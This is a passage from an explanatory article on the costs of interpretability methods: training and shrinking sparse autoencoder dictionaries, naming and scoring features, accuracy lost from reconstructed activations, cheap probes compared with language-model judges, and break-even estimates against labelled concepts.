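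Some of these new dictionaries span several layers, which makes them harder to scale. If features from every layer can contribute to every later one, doubling the number of layers roughly quadruples the number of parameters. McDougall and colleagues limited the extra computing by skipping features with a value of zero, and started training from their existing single-layer dictionaries. They also adapted existing dictionaries for the chat versions of the models instead of starting again. A user whose model changes may therefore not have to repeat all of the training.

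Using a published dictionary takes far fewer resources than making one. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* links to free weights, an online demonstration and a tutorial. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) ran both Gemma-2-9B and the encoder of a 131,072-entry dictionary on a single graphics card with 48 gigabytes of memory. The encoder takes up about 0.9 gigabytes.

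Researchers can also shrink the dictionary. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sets most of each direction's entries to zero, and its smallest version has 293 times fewer learned values than a full dictionary. The feature values from a one-step encoder are then less accurate. Searching for better values improves the results but processes only about 13,000 tokens per second on one graphics card, compared with 1.8 million for the encoder. A collection of 10 million tokens would take about 13 minutes instead of six seconds, which is acceptable for a one-off analysis but not for monitoring a busy chatbot.

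### Naming the features

Naming features has become much cheaper. In July 2024, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated that interpreting 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with the language model Llama 3.1, or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Earlier methods would have cost about $200,000. A few months later, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, put the price of naming a million features at $200.

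Naming features costs less than checking whether the names are right. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports spending about $5 to name 540 features and $45 to score the names. The table scales all these prices to a dictionary of 16,000 features.

| Task and date | Published price | Price for 16,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreting with earlier methods (2024 estimate) | $200,000 for 1.5 million | $2,133 |
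| Interpreting with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | $8,500 for 1.5 million | $91 |
| Interpreting with Llama 3.1 (2024) | $1,300 for 1.5 million | $14 |
| Naming only (Paulo and colleagues, 2024) | $200 for 1 million | $3 |
| Naming only (2025) | $5 for 540 | $148 |
| Scoring only (2025) | $45 for 540 | $1,333 |

The prices depend on the language model and on how much text it has to read, so the rows don't show a trend. Paulo and colleagues kept costs down by showing the naming model 40 passages per feature, each 32 tokens long. They also scored names more cheaply. In one of their methods, a language model predicts only whether a passage activates the feature, rather than how strongly the feature responds to every token, as in the older method.

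These savings have limits. A 32-token passage is too short to reveal a feature that tracks the subject of a whole page. Rare features need more text, and that text has to contain examples of what they respond to. When Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens through Gemma-2-9B, 15% of the features in a dictionary with 131,000 entries were never active, and another 15% were active no more than 200 times. With text closer to the dictionary's training data, only 1% were never active.

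### Accuracy lost

TCAV leaves the network unchanged, so it doesn't reduce accuracy. A bottleneck model can be less accurate than an ordinary network, as the bird experiments showed. A sparse autoencoder doesn't affect the network if people only read its features, but the network performs worse if the rest of it runs on the autoencoder's reconstructed activations.

Lieberum and colleagues measure this drop by how much the language model's loss rises. The loss for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If that probability falls from 0.50 to 0.45, the loss rises from 0.69 to 0.80.

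Rebuilding the residual stream raised the loss more than rebuilding the output of one part of a layer. The residual stream is the running total to which every layer adds its results. Suppose this total has length 100 and one layer adds a vector of length 5. A 10% error in the layer's contribution has length 0.5, but a 10% error in the total has length 10, and every later layer receives that error in its input.

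The drop can be large even with a very large dictionary. In 2024, researchers ran GPT-4 on activations rebuilt from 16 million features, and its loss rose to about that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* warns that replacing activations in several layers at once can make the drop worse, because small errors may accumulate from one layer to the next.

Users who only want to steer a model can avoid this loss. Jørgensen and Hansen calculate the part of the activations that the autoencoder fails to rebuild, change a feature, and then add the missing part back:

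new activations = rebuilt activations after the change + (original activations − rebuilt activations before the change).

If the change is zero, the result is exactly the original activations. The model keeps its full abilities, but some of them depend on the part of the activations that no feature describes. Explaining the model with the features still leaves that part unexplained.

### Detectors and language-model judges

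Monitoring adds a running cost. A company that wants to check every message its chatbot writes for personal data can read the chatbot's activations with a probe, or send each message to a second language model to judge. Peng and colleagues, citing a 2025 study by Nguyen and colleagues, say that dictionary features are becoming more competitive for known concepts, especially on cost and efficiency.

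Linear probes and dictionary-based detectors can save computation by reusing activations the chatbot has already computed. By a rough count, if the chatbot is Gemma-2-9B, a linear probe needs 3,584 multiplications per token. A detector that uses 16 dictionary entries needs about 57,000, and computing all 131,072 entries takes about 470 million. A judge the size of Gemma-2-9B needs roughly one multiplication per parameter, or 9 billion per token.

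Either kind of probe is therefore far cheaper to run than the judge. The ordinary probe saves as much without needing a dictionary, and in AxBench it detected concepts about as well as a language model did. Most of the saving disappears if the messages come from a model whose activations the company can't access. The company would then have to run another model just to get activations, which costs about as much as running a judge of the same size.

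### When would a dictionary pay for itself?

The following example is illustrative, and its prices are invented round numbers. Suppose labels cost $20 per concept, which would pay for 60 examples at 33 cents each. Training a dictionary for one layer costs $2,000, and naming its 16,000 features costs $160, or one cent each. The costs meet when

$20 × number of concepts = $2,000 + $160,

which gives 108 concepts. A user with fewer concepts in mind should pay for labels, and a user with more should train the dictionary, provided that it really does replace the labels.

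Small changes in the assumptions move this number a long way.

| Change to the example | Concepts at which the costs meet |
|---|---|
| No change | 108 |
| The user also pays $1,333 to score the names | 175 |
| The dictionary lacks 30% of the concepts, which then need labels | 154 |
| Finding each feature takes half the usual labels | 216 |
| Finding each feature takes all the usual labels | never |
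| The user studies five layers | 540 |
| Someone else has published the dictionary, but without names | 8 |

An autoencoder may have no feature for the concept a user wants. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that smaller autoencoders completely miss some features that larger ones capture. The user may also need labeled examples to find out that a concept is missing, because a search through the feature names can fail when the right feature exists but has the wrong name.

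The "never" row is realistic too, because finding a reliable feature often requires labels anyway. Jørgensen and Hansen needed at least 50 posts per tag. For most of the forums, their whole experiment took up to 24 hours on one node with H100 processors. Someone who already has 50 labelled posts can train a probe in seconds.

The same 60 labeled pictures also work for every layer and for the next network, while a dictionary usually fits only one layer of one network. Studying five layers therefore multiplies the break-even point by five. But using a published dictionary avoids the largest part of the work, and if its features are already named, looking up even a single concept may take less work than labeling pictures for it.

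The calculation counts only concepts the user already wants, so it omits the value of features that reveal something nobody had thought to ask about. Finding such features is the main reason to train a dictionary.

### People's time

Naming 16,000 features may cost only a few dollars, but someone still has to read the names. At five seconds each, that takes 22 hours. A million names would take about 35 40-hour weeks. People struggle with lists of 32 concepts, so nobody is likely to read thousands of names carefully.

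In practice, researchers filter the extracted features before examining them, for example by how well each one predicts an outcome. This makes the work manageable, but it can remove a rare and important feature before anyone sees it.

Using user-specified concepts takes less reading than extracting features, but more expertise. A dermatologist has to decide which signs matter, choose or check the examples, and judge whether the results make sense. Comparing several layers and related concepts, as Nicolson and colleagues recommend, adds to this work. FastCAV reduces computing time but not the dermatologist's time, which probably costs more.

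### What mistakes cost

Leaving a concept untested adds no expense until the network fails because of that concept. In the experiments by Adebayo and colleagues, spending more on labels for medical concepts would not have revealed that the network relied on the hospital tag. A dictionary of extracted features might have revealed this, but only if it had an entry for the tag and someone noticed that entry.

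Automatic naming also produces wrong names in predictable ways. Names based only on the strongest passages tend to be too narrow, like "baseball" for the sports feature. Paulo and colleagues found that names can become too broad when the language model reads passages from across the whole range of activation. They also describe a feature in Gemma-2-9B that makes the model write words related to reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple description. A name based only on that text could miss what the feature does.

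*SAGE* (2025) criticises methods that accept a language model's first explanation of a feature, because they often don't test it and overlook features with several meanings. It proposes testing several explanations of each feature and refining them over several rounds. This should catch more mistakes, but each round requires more calls to the language model.

If the labels needed to check one feature's name by hand cost, say, $20, checking all 16,000 names would cost $320,000. It therefore makes sense to check only the features that a decision depends on. But people choose which features to examine partly by their names. If a feature for the type of scanner is named "bone density", a hospital may accept it as a sensible medical cue and never pay the $20 to check it.
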